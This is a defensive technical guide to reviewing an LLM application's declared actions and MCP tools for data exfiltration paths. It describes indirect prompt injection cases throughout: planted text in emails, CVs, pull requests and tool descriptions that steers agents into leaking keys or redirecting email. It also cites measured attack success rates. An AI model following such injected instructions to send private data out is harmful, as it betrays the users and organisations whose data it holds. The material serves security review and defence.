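# Reviewing the declared actions of an LLM application for data exfiltration paths

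## How an LLM application acts, and how its actions can leak data

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It can't open a mailbox or look up a customer on its own. An LLM application is the software around the model, which provides functions the model can request, such as reading the inbox, searching the customer records or sending a mailing. Vendors call these functions tools, connectors or plugins, and the word "action" covers them all. The actions an application makes available to its model are its declared action set.

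Apart from the answer on the user's screen, the model can affect the outside world only through these actions. The list of them is therefore a good place to look for exfiltration paths, meaning ways that private data could reach someone who is not entitled to it. A defender reviews the declared action set by working out which sequences of actions could end with an outsider seeing private data. How risky an action is depends on the application. A function that mails every subscriber is unremarkable in a newsletter product whose model can't reach any secrets, but it is alarming in an assistant that also reads the chief executive's inbox.

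### One action call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an office assistant whether a supplier's invoice has arrived. The application sends the model the user's question and the definitions of the available actions, which are plain text in the model's prompt. Anthropic's *Define tools*, in the Claude documentation, describes how the service builds a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) from the definitions and the developer's own instructions. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same arrangement for the GPT models.

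The model then writes a call, which consists of the name of an action and values for its parameters. Here, the action is to search the inbox, and the search term is the supplier's name. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. The application searches the mailbox with whatever credentials it holds, then sends the model a new request containing the conversation so far and the result. The model either answers the user or writes another call, and the process repeats until the model makes no more calls.

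Two details of this cycle matter for security. First, the model's context now contains the search result, such as three emails written by outsiders, alongside the user's question. Second, when the application's own code executes the call, a defender can add a check before it runs. However, Anthropic runs web search, web page fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the application commonly sees those calls only after they have run.

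An action definition has three main fields. OpenAI uses an email action with two parameters, a recipient and a body, in one of its code samples. A definition for such an action, in Anthropic's format, could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email from the company account. Use when the user asks for a message to go out.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
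    "properties": {
      "to":   { "type": "string", "description": "Recipient's address" },
      "body": { "type": "string", "description": "Text of the message" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
}
```

The name identifies the action. The description explains in ordinary language what the action does and when to use it. The schema lists the parameters and the type of value each accepts. A defender can see from this definition that `to` accepts any string, so the definition allows the model to write to anybody. The code behind the action might still refuse outside addresses, but the model never receives that code, and someone who reads only the definition doesn't see it either.

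Developers get some of their definitions from others. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for servers to publish actions that LLM applications can discover and call. In the July 2026 version, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an application requests a server's list of actions and receives a name, a description and an input schema for each, along with some optional fields. The list may change over time. Because the model reads these descriptions, whoever writes them has some influence over it. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) mentions attackers who tamper with the documentation of actions to steer the model's choice among them.

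### Why the model can't tell data from instructions

A database query can mark a customer's name as data, so that the database engine never runs it as a command, whatever the customer typed. Language models have no such mechanism. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, with no distinction between instructions and data. His example is a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction.

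In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads while doing a task, and the model follows them. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), it's enough to place text somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page, email, document or database record. Any text that an untrusted person could have written is untrusted, even if it is stored in a reputable system.

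Model developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each stretch of text in tags that give its role (system, user, tool output) and training the model to give tool output no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether the tags work by training small classifiers to identify, from a model's internal state, which role the model assigns to each token. In one test on an open OpenAI model, a conversation that included the model's own reasoning was tagged entirely as user text. The classifier still rated the reasoning passages 85% "reasoning" and only 2% "user", because the style of the text had overridden the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

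Estimates of how often such attacks succeed vary enormously with the model and the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Around 3% succeeded, ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants had an advantage over real attackers because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But in most scenarios they also had to keep the user from noticing, which a real attacker might not bother to do. The models date from 2025, and their successors may resist attacks better.

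Even the lowest of those rates is worrying, because an attacker can easily make many attempts. If attempts were independent (they aren't quite), 200 emails at 0.5% each would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success.

Some researchers want to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines this separation and offers a way to measure it. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture so that data tokens have a different internal representation from instruction tokens at the first layer. ASIDE models score better on separation, but they don't guarantee it as a database does, and David C thinks that a complete fix may never come. Defenders are safer assuming that anyone whose text reaches the model can sometimes control what it does next.

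### The confused deputy

An attacker who steers the model can use its actions. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, which *LLM agents security duality* credits to Hardy in 1988. A program with legitimate authority misuses it on behalf of somebody who has none, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break an access control.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains untrusted text with instructions to do something else, such as forward data or start a payment. The agent hands the request to a finance agent without passing on the restriction to reading. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment or forwarding goes through. The service that carries it out can verify who called it but cannot detect that text in an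 email caused the call.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term "deputy problem" more narrowly, for cases where the user lacks a permission that the agent holds, as when an employee asks for everyone's salaries and the agent fetches them with its own wider access. The invoice case doesn't fit this definition, because the user had every right to the data and it was the email's author who had none.

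Classic confused deputies can be fixed, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should limit the damage instead. He measures that damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same actions. This standard is demanding, and defenders can apply it by examining the application's declared actions.

### Three conditions for a leak

A steerable application can leak data only under certain conditions. The most widely used account of them comes from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), a weblog post of 16 June, names three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an application combines all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the model fetch private data and send it to the attacker.

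None of the three conditions is enough on its own to let an attacker steal data. An application that reads private files but sees no text from outsiders and sends nothing gives an attacker no way to steer it and no route for getting the data out. One that only summarizes public web pages may follow a planted instruction, but the worst result is a bad summary. One that sends messages but can't reach private data has nothing to leak, though it could still send spam. Willison attributes the danger to the combination and notes that users can easily create it by mixing MCP servers from different sources. A single email connection can supply all three conditions if it both reads and sends messages.

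*Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026), from the security company Snyk, shows how two actions that look harmless can together leak data. In its example, a support agent has two actions: one fetches the logs of a failed software build, and the other posts a comment on a public issue page. An attacker hides an instruction in the description of a proposed code change, which reaches the model as part of the user's request. The agent then fetches the logs, which contain passwords and access keys, and posts the keys in a public comment. Both actions worked as intended. Because the untrusted text arrived in the request and not through either action, a review that looked for such text only in the results of actions would have missed it.

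Willison's conditions describe theft, but data can also leak by accident. In Snyk's second example, which has no attacker, a user asks for a report on the top five customers to be shared with the team on Slack, a workplace chat service. One agent pulls names, email addresses and account balances from the database, and another posts them to a channel that partners and contractors can see. The leak required only private data and an outside audience. Snyk sells security products and built both examples to make its case, but the mechanism is easy to check against any application's list of actions.

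### Attackers read the same list

MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends the catalogue to development teams as a shared vocabulary for security risks. Two ATLAS entries directly concern declared actions.

The first, AML.T0086 (*Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*), covers the leak itself. MITRE defines it as using an agent's write-capable actions to pass data to an adversary. The action's parameters carry the sensitive information to a place the adversary controls, such as an inbox, a document or a server, and the operation looks legitimate. Besides sending email, the entry lists editing documents, updating customer records and generating images.

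The second, AML.T0084.001, covers the preparation. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* describes adversaries who find out which actions an agent has, so they can learn what data it can reach and which exfiltration paths exist, such as sending email. They can also use the list to choose which agents to attack. They may get it from configuration files or, according to MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, by asking the agent what tools it has. The contestants studied by Dziemian and colleagues were told the name of the target action, and the researchers note that real attackers would have to do this reconnaissance first.

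The action definitions sit in the model's prompt, and the model can repeat them to anyone who asks persuasively. Rather than rely on keeping the list secret, it seems wiser for a defender to assume that an attacker will have it, and to look through it first for ways to extract data.

### Threat modelling when the model picks the order

Threat modelling is the practice of working out from a system's design how someone could attack it. The analyst usually starts with a data-flow diagram, which shows the people, programs and data stores involved, with arrows for the data that moves between them. The analyst then identifies the trust boundaries, where data passes between parties that don't fully trust each other, such as the public internet and a company's server, and goes through a checklist of threats at each crossing. The best-known checklist is STRIDE, developed at Microsoft in the late 1990s,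 which stands for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying what one did), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Exfiltration is information disclosure, and a confused deputy usually also involves elevation of privilege.

In conventional software, the programmer decides how data flows between functions. If no code passes the payroll table to the mailing function, that flow doesn't exist. In an LLM application, the model chooses the calls at run time, and everything it has read can influence the parameters of the next one. Model Context Protocol describes its actions as "model-controlled" for this reason. The developer's prompt may recommend an order, as the prompt of Snyk's support agent did, but that doesn't rule out other orders. Unless code outside the model forbids it, the analyst has to assume that data can flow from any action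 to any other. Ten actions give 90 possible flows, whereas a programmer might have written a dozen. Most won't matter, and a review needs a quick way to find the few that do.

The review proceeds as follows:

1. List every action that the model can call, including those that arrive through MCP servers and plugins.
2. Label each action by what it can read and where it can send.
3. Judge each action that sends, mass email above all, by who receives the message and what the model could have read beforehand.
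4. Check the actions that don't look like sending for other ways to carry data out.
5. Trace the feasible sequences that run from private data to an outsider, and rank them.
6. Close the paths that matter, in code that the model can't override.
7. Note what the definitions can't reveal, test for it by other means, and repeat the review when the list changes.

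## Listing every action the application can take

A reviewer has to list every action before judging risk, because they can't assess an action that is missing from the list. Few applications keep a complete list in one place. Developers write some actions and import others from servers, and the platform adds a few that the developers didn't request.

The best place to start is the request that the application sends to the model. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) examined four desktop applications that use MCP: Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. Each request lists the actions of every connected server together with the application's built-in ones, such as reading a local file. They read these requests in OpenAI's logs. A defender can do the same, or add a line of code that saves each request before it is sent.

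A captured request shows which actions the model could choose from, but only for one user at one moment. An administrator may get actions that a sales clerk doesn't. The reviewer should capture a request for each kind of user and each mode of the product, then trace every action back to the file, setting or server that supplied it. Those sources will usually contain actions that none of the captured requests included.

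### Where the definitions come from

The application's configuration file names its Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, with a start-up command for each server that runs on the user's machine and a web address for each remote one. The reviewer sends every server a `tools/list` request and keeps the full reply. Long lists arrive in pages, and a reviewer who ignores the marker for the next page will miss the rest. Under the current MCP specification, the list may depend on the credential in the request, so the reviewer should use the application's own credential rather than a personal one. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, lists no longer vary from one connection to another.

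The record needs the server's address as well as the action's name, because action names are unique only within a server. Two servers can both offer `send_email`, for example. When Li and Gao gave Cursor two servers with the same action name, it ran whichever action came first in its list, even when the model had picked the other. The server's name can't replace its address, because *mcp_types*, the reference for the Model Context Protocol's Python library, describes that name as self-reported and unverified.

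MCP servers also publish `resources/list`, which covers documents the application can fetch, and `prompts/list`, which covers ready-made prompts. Both can add text to the model's context, although neither contains actions. The resource list may be incomplete, because an action's result can link to a resource that isn't on it.

The easiest way to find actions in the application's own code is to work backwards from the line that passes their definitions to the model. Many frameworks let a developer turn a function into an action by writing a marker, called a decorator, above it. Searching for the decorator finds most of these actions, but it won't find definitions that the program assembles while running.

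Actions can also come from an OpenAPI file, a machine-readable description of a web service that lists each operation and its parameters. Some agent platforms turn every operation in the file into an action. A developer who imports the whole file so that the model can look up orders may also give it the operations that export customer records and change delivery addresses. The reviewer should check whether the platform has switched on each operation in the file.

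An assistant on a hosted agent platform may have no code to search, because someone built it by selecting connectors on a settings page. The reviewer then has to export that configuration or copy it down. It also helps to record who can change the settings, since anyone who can is able to add an action without a developer seeing it.

The last source is other agents. If one agent can pass work to another, its own list may show a single action such as `ask_finance_agent`, with one free-text parameter, but that action can do whatever the finance agent can do. In the invoice case described earlier, the payment went through an agent of this kind. The reviewer repeats the inventory for every agent the first can reach, directly or through other agents.

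### Capabilities that no definition mentions

Some capabilities are never defined in the developer's code. Web browsing and code execution, for example, are often turned on with a single switch in the model provider's settings. The reviewer should list these too, and note which sites the browser can open. A single entry for code execution covers many possible actions, because a program can do anything its environment permits. A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog warns that a single injected instruction could cause a leak if an agent has unrestricted access to a command line. The reviewer should therefore record which files the code can read and which network addresses it can contact.

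Many assistants save notes from one conversation and load them into later ones. This memory is easy to overlook when the application handles it automatically, because the model never calls an action. Private data saved on Monday can end up in the model's context on Thursday, alongside an email from a stranger. The inventory should state what the application saves, how long it keeps it, and whose conversations can load it.

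The chat window can also send requests when it displays an answer. If the answer contains the address of an image, many chat windows immediately request the image from the server at that address. Link previews work the same way. Developers tend not to count this as an action of the application because the user's browser or the chat program makes the request. A reviewer can test for it by displaying an answer that contains an image from a server the company owns, then checking that server's log for the request.

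Logs and notifications also carry data to people. The MCP specification recommends that applications log their use of actions for audit, but these logs often contain the parameters and results, and many companies send their logs to an outside monitoring service. A failed call may trigger an email or chat message containing the error text. The reviewer should find out who reads these logs and messages. MCP also lets a server mark a parameter so that the application copies its value into the header of the web request, where proxies and other machines along the route can read it. The specification advises server developers not to mark passwords or personal data this way.

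Finally, an MCP server may answer a call with a request for more information, such as the user's account name. The value then goes to the server even though the action's schema never listed it. Under the November 2025 schema (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a server could also request that the application's model generate text and that the prompt include context from other connected servers, though the application may refuse. The July 2026 revision deprecated this feature, called sampling, but it will keep working for at least a year, so the reviewer should check whether the application supports it.

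### Asking the model is only a cross-check

Asking the assistant what it can do doesn't replace compiling this list, because its answer is generated text and can omit actions the application can take or include ones it can't.

A model asked to list its actions could presumably name some that have been removed, since models sometimes try to call such actions. Li and Gao removed a server and then continued an earlier conversation that mentioned the server's actions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes called an action that was no longer on the list. None of the four applications in the study checked whether the action still existed before trying to run it.

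Omissions from the model's answer are more dangerous. The developer may have told the model not to discuss its actions, or the model may summarize forty of them as "I can help with email and documents". It also can't report what it has no information about, such as the permissions of an access key or what the chat window does with an image.

Once the inventory is finished, it is still worth asking the model, in a fresh conversation, what actions it can take. If it names an action that isn't in the inventory, the reviewer should find out where that action came from. If it names nothing new, that is very weak evidence that the inventory is complete.

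### What to record for each action

The reviewer lists each action's parameters along with its name, and notes whether the application, the user or the model sets each value. An attacker who steers the model can choose any value the model writes. An MCP action that lists no parameters may still accept some, because the schema `{"type": "object"}` permits any fields. The MCP specification recommends a stricter schema that rejects them.

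Next, the reviewer should record the credential that the action uses and what it actually permits, as shown on the service's permissions page. An action's description may mention only sending newsletters, while its access key also permits downloading the contact list. The reviewer should also note whether the key belongs to the person using the assistant or to a shared account, since a shared account often has access to data that the person doesn't.

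The record also covers what the action returns. MCP lets a server publish a schema for its results, but this is optional. A test call with dummy data is more informative. Error messages count as results, because the model normally reads them. Side effects are anything else the action causes, such as copies, notifications, public pages, or calendar entries.

The final field, approval, should record whether the application asks the user to confirm the action and what it shows them. The four applications in Li and Gao's study ask the user to confirm each call by default, but they also have an automatic mode that skips confirmation for some or all actions. Three of the four show only a short summary by default, so a user may learn that an email was sent without seeing the address it went to. To prevent exfiltration, the MCP specification recommends showing the user the parameters before the call.

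Here is a filled record for an invented outdoor shop, whose marketing staff use an assistant to write and send newsletters.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | `send_campaign` |
| Source | The mailing company's remote MCP server; full definition saved on 5 October 2026; implementation not seen |
| Parameters | `segment_id`: the model picks any customer group in the account. `subject` and `body`: the model writes free text. `sender`: the application always uses the shop's address |
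| Credential | One access key that the whole marketing department shares |
| Real scope | Sending campaigns, creating customer groups and exporting all contacts |
| Returns | Campaign number, number of recipients, and the addresses that rejected the message |
| Side effects | Emails everyone in the group; adds the message to a public archive page; the mailing company keeps a copy |
| Approval | A dialog shows the subject and the group's name, but not the body; scheduled campaigns skip the dialog |
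| Evidence | Saved definition, permissions page, one test message to a staff-only group |
| Not yet known | Whether a stranger can join a group through the shop's website |

The definition would have supplied little more than the first few entries. The reviewer found the public archive by sending a test message and learned of the export permission from the key's settings. Anything still unknown should stay in the record as an open question, because a reader could mistake a blank field for a "no".

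### What MCP annotations can add

An MCP definition may contain annotations, which are optional fields in which the server describes how an action behaves. Four of them are true-or-false hints. The current Python library gives them these meanings:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The action doesn't modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | It may make destructive changes, not only additions | true |
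| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | It may interact with an open-ended set of outside parties | true |

The second and third hints apply only to actions that aren't read-only. By default, an action without annotations counts as one that can make destructive changes and interact with external entities. Many servers omit the hints, so a reviewer will often need to apply these defaults.

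The Model Context Protocol specification requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because the server's author writes them and nothing checks them. A server can label an action read-only even if the action deletes files. During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how an application could use an annotation that it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted applications to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The protocol's maintainers describe the outcome as a compromise in which each application decides how much weight to give an annotation based on what it knows about the server. A company can reasonably rely on annotations from a server that it wrote and runs itself. The maintainers admit that, in practice, most applications trust a server simply because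 a user installed it.

Even accurate annotations don't show whether a tool can leak private data. A developer can correctly mark a web search tool as read-only because it changes nothing, but the search terms still leave the company. `openWorldHint` is more useful because it indicates whether a tool may interact with outside systems, but "outside" can mean beyond the machine or beyond the corporate network, depending on where the server runs. No hint indicates whether a tool's results contain private data. A joint proposal from GitHub and OpenAI would add annotations for trust and sensitivity, but it was still a draft in March 2026.

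The reviewer should record the hints as claims by the server's author. An action named `update_contact` with `readOnlyHint` set to true deserves a closer look, because the name contradicts the hint, either by mistake or on purpose.

### Extracting actions from source code

Searching a large codebase by hand is slow, and two research groups have built programs that do part of it. Li and Gao's program, MCPInspect, parses each Python, JavaScript or TypeScript file into a tree of the code's structure, then looks for the standard ways of registering an action, such as a decorator or a call to `addTool`. It follows imports when an action's definition and working code are in different files, and it traces the other functions that the action calls. The output includes each action's parameters, description and location in the code, which gives a reviewer a good start on the record.

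The researchers collected 67,057 servers from six registries in mid-2025 and ran MCPInspect on the servers from four of those registries. It flagged 833 servers for exploitable flaws, such as running a parameter as code, and 18 for suspicious descriptions. The researchers manually checked a random 41 of the 377 servers flagged for flaws in one registry and confirmed flaws in 37 (90%). They didn't measure what share of all actions MCPInspect extracts, the figure a reviewer would most want. It misses actions that a program adds in a loop from a list, and it failed on some files because of syntax errors.

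*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a program of the same name that covers whole applications as well as servers. It recognizes 12 ways of declaring an action in Python and reads nine formats of MCP configuration file. It can also connect to a running local server and list its actions without executing them. Its creators tested it on 22 code samples in which they had marked 42 vulnerabilities. It found 40 of them and raised six false alarms, while Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found ten of the 42. The gap partly reflects how the comparison was set up, because the same people built the program and the test, and Semgrep's rules weren't written with agents in mind. Agent Audit also follows data only within a single function, and it checks JavaScript and TypeScript only with text patterns. The test didn't measure whether its list of actions is complete.

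Neither program can replace the inventory, but both help check it. The reviewer compares the extracted list with the captured requests and the servers' own lists, then explains every difference. An action found only in the code may be unused or may appear only for certain customers. If an action appears only in the requests, it probably came from a server or from a loop that the extraction program couldn't follow.

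Extraction also needs source code, which isn't always available. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, Arizona State University, 2026) found that 3,007 of the 18,770 active servers in the official MCP Registry (16.0%) gave a remote address but neither a software package nor a link to source code. For these servers, a reviewer can read only the definition. Another obstacle is that 1,210 servers in the registry (6.4%) required a secret, such as an access key, even for a test connection.

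The count doesn't show how widely people use those servers. Some vendors may share their code on request, but even a public repository doesn't prove that the remote server runs the same code. The sample record therefore includes the entry "implementation not seen", since an implementation may do more than its definition declares.

### When the list changes

An inventory describes the application's actions as of the day it was compiled. When a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server later changes its list, the application may not be notified. Under the July 2026 revision of the protocol, the application has to subscribe to change notices, which only some servers offer. Each list also comes with a suggested lifetime for cached copies, but the MCP documentation describes this as an estimate, and the server may change the list sooner.

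The applications that Li and Gao studied fetch new definitions when they restart, without checking the content. Servers that run on the user's machine can also change without notice. A common start-up command, `npx` with the "latest" tag, downloads the newest version of a server each time it runs.

Since descriptions influence the model, a change in wording alone can be dangerous. In one of Li and Gao's experiments, a malicious action description on one server made the model replace the recipient of an email that it sent through a different server. The attack worked for most combinations of a model with Cursor, Windsurf or Cline. The malicious action never ran, so a reviewer who skips changes to unused actions would miss an attack like this.

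The owner of a server can change too. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links in the four registries that index servers hosted elsewhere, and 212 of them pointed to GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register. Another 304 servers had moved to renamed accounts, and the old names were available. Whoever registered one of these names could publish new definitions at an address that users already trusted.

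The practical defence against changed definitions is to compare them with a saved snapshot. For each action, the reviewer stores the full definition and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character does. The hash should cover the name, description, schemas and annotations, with the fields in a fixed order so that reordering them doesn't change it. The application recomputes the hash whenever it fetches a definition, and withholds a new or altered action from the model until someone has read the difference. For example, if `send_campaign` gains an optional `cc` parameter, its hash changes, so the application withholds the action and the reviewer can use the stored definition to see what changed. Agent Audit includes a rule that detects definitions that differ from a saved baseline.

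A hash of the definition can't detect code changes that leave the definition the same. If the server runs locally, the developer can also pin the version and hash the package. Remote servers have no equivalent, so the reviewer depends on the vendor's announcements and repeated tests.

Some applications have a large catalogue of actions and load each action's definition only when a task seems to need it. For these applications, the snapshot should cover the whole catalogue, because a captured request will include only a few entries. If nobody can list the catalogue in advance, the application should refuse any action that isn't on an approved list.

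Plenty of risky changes leave every definition untouched. A reviewer should reopen the inventory when any of the following happens:

- Someone adds a server, a connector or another agent, or a server changes its owner or address.
- An access key gains permissions, or the data behind an action grows to include something sensitive.
- New people can see where an action writes, for example because a chat channel now admits contractors.
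- Someone turns off a confirmation dialog or allows scheduled runs.
- The application adopts a new model or framework version, which may bring built-in actions with it.
- The chat window starts to display images or link previews.

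## Labelling each action by what it reads and where it sends

Once the inventory is complete, the reviewer gives each action up to three labels, one for each of Willison's conditions for a leak. Each label has a test question:

| Label | Test question |
|---|---|
| Ingesting | Could any part of the result contain text that someone outside the application's trust wrote? |
| Private-read | Could any part of the result contain data that some people aren't entitled to see? |
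| Outbound | Could anyone who isn't entitled to the data see what the call sends or changes? |

All three questions are about what could happen, so an action that nearly always returns harmless text still gets a label if one field might not be harmless. A user's own calendar counts as private because strangers aren't allowed to read it, even though the user can read all of it.

These categories are well established. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) sorts 12,230 actions from 1,360 MCP servers into equivalent classes, which it calls external ingestion, privacy access and network access tools. An LLM proposed the labels from the servers' definitions, and human reviewers agreed with 85.5% of its proposals. Snyk calls the classes untrusted content, private data and public sink tools, and applies them to the coding application Cursor when it is connected to the ticket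 tracker Jira. Anyone could submit a ticket for Cursor to read, and Cursor could also read files on the developer's computer and send their contents out in the address of a web request.

Tim Kellogg proposes a simpler scheme, described by Willison (2025). An action is red if it exposes the model to untrusted instructions, and blue if it does something critical that an attacker shouldn't be able to trigger. Two colours are enough for a team that only wants to keep red and blue actions apart. To trace a leak, though, the reviewer also needs to know whether a blue action reads the private data or sends it out. Kellogg suggests storing the colours in `_meta`, a spare field in MCP definitions, which would work equally well for three labels.

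### Actions with more than one label

An action that reads email usually needs two labels, because a mailbox holds private correspondence and anybody can write to it. Zhao and colleagues tested some attacks that relied on this. In one, a single Microsoft 365 server delivered an email containing the planted instructions, retrieved older emails as the private data, and sent that data out. The attack worked in three of ten attempts.

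When the researchers ran the actions, they confirmed at least one of the three capabilities in 1,062 of them, but more than one in only 19. The true overlap is probably larger. In one of their examples, the LLM gives only the ingestion label to an action that searches Google, Google Scholar and YouTube, although every query goes to an outside company.

Two of the 1,062 actions had all three capabilities. One of them, `execute-command`, runs whatever command the model writes. It can download a web page, read a configuration file containing access keys, and upload that file to a server. An action like this is a complete exfiltration path by itself, so the reviewer should look for such actions before labelling anything else.

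### Labelling field by field

An action's name describes its main purpose, but a leak may depend on a minor field. The reviewer should therefore label each parameter and each result field separately, then give the action all of those labels.

Suppose the outdoor shop's assistant has an action called `get_customer`, which returns an email address, an order history and a delivery note. All three fields are private. The delivery note is also untrusted, because customers type it into a form on the shop's website, and anyone can become a customer by placing a small order. The action therefore gets both the private-read and ingesting labels.

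Actions that mainly write can return untrusted text too. For example, the result of merging a pull request (a proposed code change) may include the request's title, which its author chose. Zhang and colleagues at Arizona State University compared two ways of finding such fields from definitions alone. Their program, MCPSec, uses an LLM to trace where each field of the result might come from. A simpler agent, built on the same LLM, classified each action as a whole. Of 95 actions that the researchers had confirmed could deliver planted instructions, the simpler agent missed 14 and MCPSec missed one. Twelve of those 14 belonged to workplace services such as GitHub and Slack. The agent classified merging pull requests and fetching user profiles as trusted operations, while MCPSec identified the titles and profile biographies as text written by other GitHub users.

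Untrusted text also appears in technical sources. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) lists file contents, the output of other programs, version histories, documentation and server logs among the places to check. A log, for example, may record whatever a visitor typed. Zhang and colleagues still count text as attacker-controlled after the application has saved it in a local folder or cache.

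Parameters need the same attention. One server that Hou and colleagues examined offers an action called `fetch_html`, which downloads a web page. Its definition lists only one parameter, the page's address, but the code also accepts request headers and sends both values with the request. A reviewer who reads only the definition would miss the headers as a second outbound field.

The reviewer also has to check whether the model controls a parameter. Hou and colleagues treat a value as controlled unless the code replaces it with a constant or restricts it to a closed list of safe values. This check removes many false leads. They rejected 216 of the 549 groups of suspected flaws in their first review, 122 because the caller's input didn't determine where a request went and another 53 because the target was effectively fixed.

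### Grading ingesting actions

The label records only that an action can bring in untrusted text. Zhang and colleagues grade the risk on four axes: how faithfully the action preserves an outsider's text, who can write that text, whether the output can express an instruction, and whether anything filters it. A high score always means high risk, so an action with no filtering scores High on the last axis.

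They contrast an action that returns a numeric account balance with one that returns comments from an issue page. The rubric would score them roughly like this, assuming that neither server filters its results:

| Axis | Account balance | Issue comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Low: the bank calculates a number | High: comments arrive word for word |
| Attacker's control | Low: outsiders can't write to this field | Medium: anyone with an account can comment |
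| Expressiveness | Low: a number can't give an instruction | High: free text |
| Filtering | High: none | High: none |

The balance can't carry an instruction, so it doesn't need a filter and the action that returns it doesn't need the ingesting label. That would change if the bank added recent payments to the result, because the payer writes each payment's reference and could put an instruction there.

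The comments score only Medium for control because the rubric gives that grade to every source that requires an account. The grade can mislead because an attacker can get an account in a minute on a site with free registration, while a company's internal wiki may be open only to staff. The reviewer should note who can register and raise the grade to High if anyone can.

A Low expressiveness score is a good reason to drop the label, but a Low fidelity score is a weaker one. MCPSec flagged 143 of the 177 actions the researchers sampled from 20 popular servers. When the researchers ran the flagged actions, 16 returned outside text word for word. Another 88 changed the text, for example by selecting certain fields, but the result could still contain an instruction. Even a summary may repeat a planted sentence.

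Filtering is hard to judge from an action's definition. In the source code, 132 of the 143 flagged actions had no filter, five had a partial one and six had an effective one. A reviewer who can't see the code should therefore assume there is no filter. Under the rubric, a length limit is only partial protection, since a short instruction may still fit.

### Grading private-read actions

For a private-read action, the reviewer grades how sensitive the data is and how much of it the action can reach. Passwords and access keys rank as the most sensitive, because whoever obtains them can read more data without using the assistant again. Health, pay and bank records come next, followed by ordinary internal documents.

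Some sensitive sources are easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues built test attacks around an action that prints a program's environment variables, where developers often keep access keys, and another that lists the assistant's own recent calls. That list could contain private data the assistant handled earlier, even if the action that read the data is no longer available.

Breadth depends on who chooses the record. Suppose that `get_order` takes an order number and returns one order. If the application takes the number from the signed-in customer's account, the action reaches only that customer's data. If the model writes the number, an attacker can make it request other people's orders one after another. The reviewer can use these grades:

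- **Narrow:** the application selects the record, and it belongs to the current user.
- **Medium:** the model can select any record, but each call returns only one.
- **Broad:** one call can return many records, or the action accepts a free database query.

The reviewer should also note whether the records belong to the user or to other people, and can usually tell from the credential recorded in the inventory. If the service enforces each user's own permissions, the action can read only what that user could have opened directly, though that can still include files worth stealing, such as an executive's own.

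### Grading outbound actions

Outbound actions need three grades: how freely the model can choose the recipient, how much text fits in one call, and how likely the call is to go unnoticed. A workable scale is:

| Grade | Destination control | Capacity per call | Chance of going unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The model can write any address | More than 1,000 characters | Nobody normally looks at the call or its effects |
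| Medium | The model picks from a list | 20 to 1,000 characters | Someone could find it afterwards |
| Low | The application sets the recipient | Fewer than 20 characters | A person must approve the recipient and the full content first |

A Low grade for destination control doesn't make an action safe. An action that posts to one public web page always uses the same destination, but an attacker can read the data by visiting the page. The reviewer should therefore record the audience next to the grade, such as "anyone on the internet" or "the finance team". Mass email needs a closer look than its definition suggests, partly because strangers who can add themselves to a mailing list can receive the data without controlling the model's choice of destination.

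Capacity is the total text that a recipient could see from one call, across all its parameters and attachments. The schema sometimes gives a maximum length. If it doesn't, the reviewer can look up the service's limit or send a long dummy message. Even a short field like a subject line can hold a secret such as a 40-character access key, while a list of 10,000 customers at 50 characters each needs 500,000 characters.

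A parameter that accepts only listed values also has some capacity. If the list has *n* values, each choice carries at most log₂ *n* bits. With 16 values, that is 4 bits per call. A random key of 40 letters and digits contains about 238 bits, so an attacker would need at least 60 calls to send it. Someone might notice that many calls, but might not if the assistant works overnight. The 20-character limit in the scale is therefore only a convention, and a parameter rated Low can still have some capacity.

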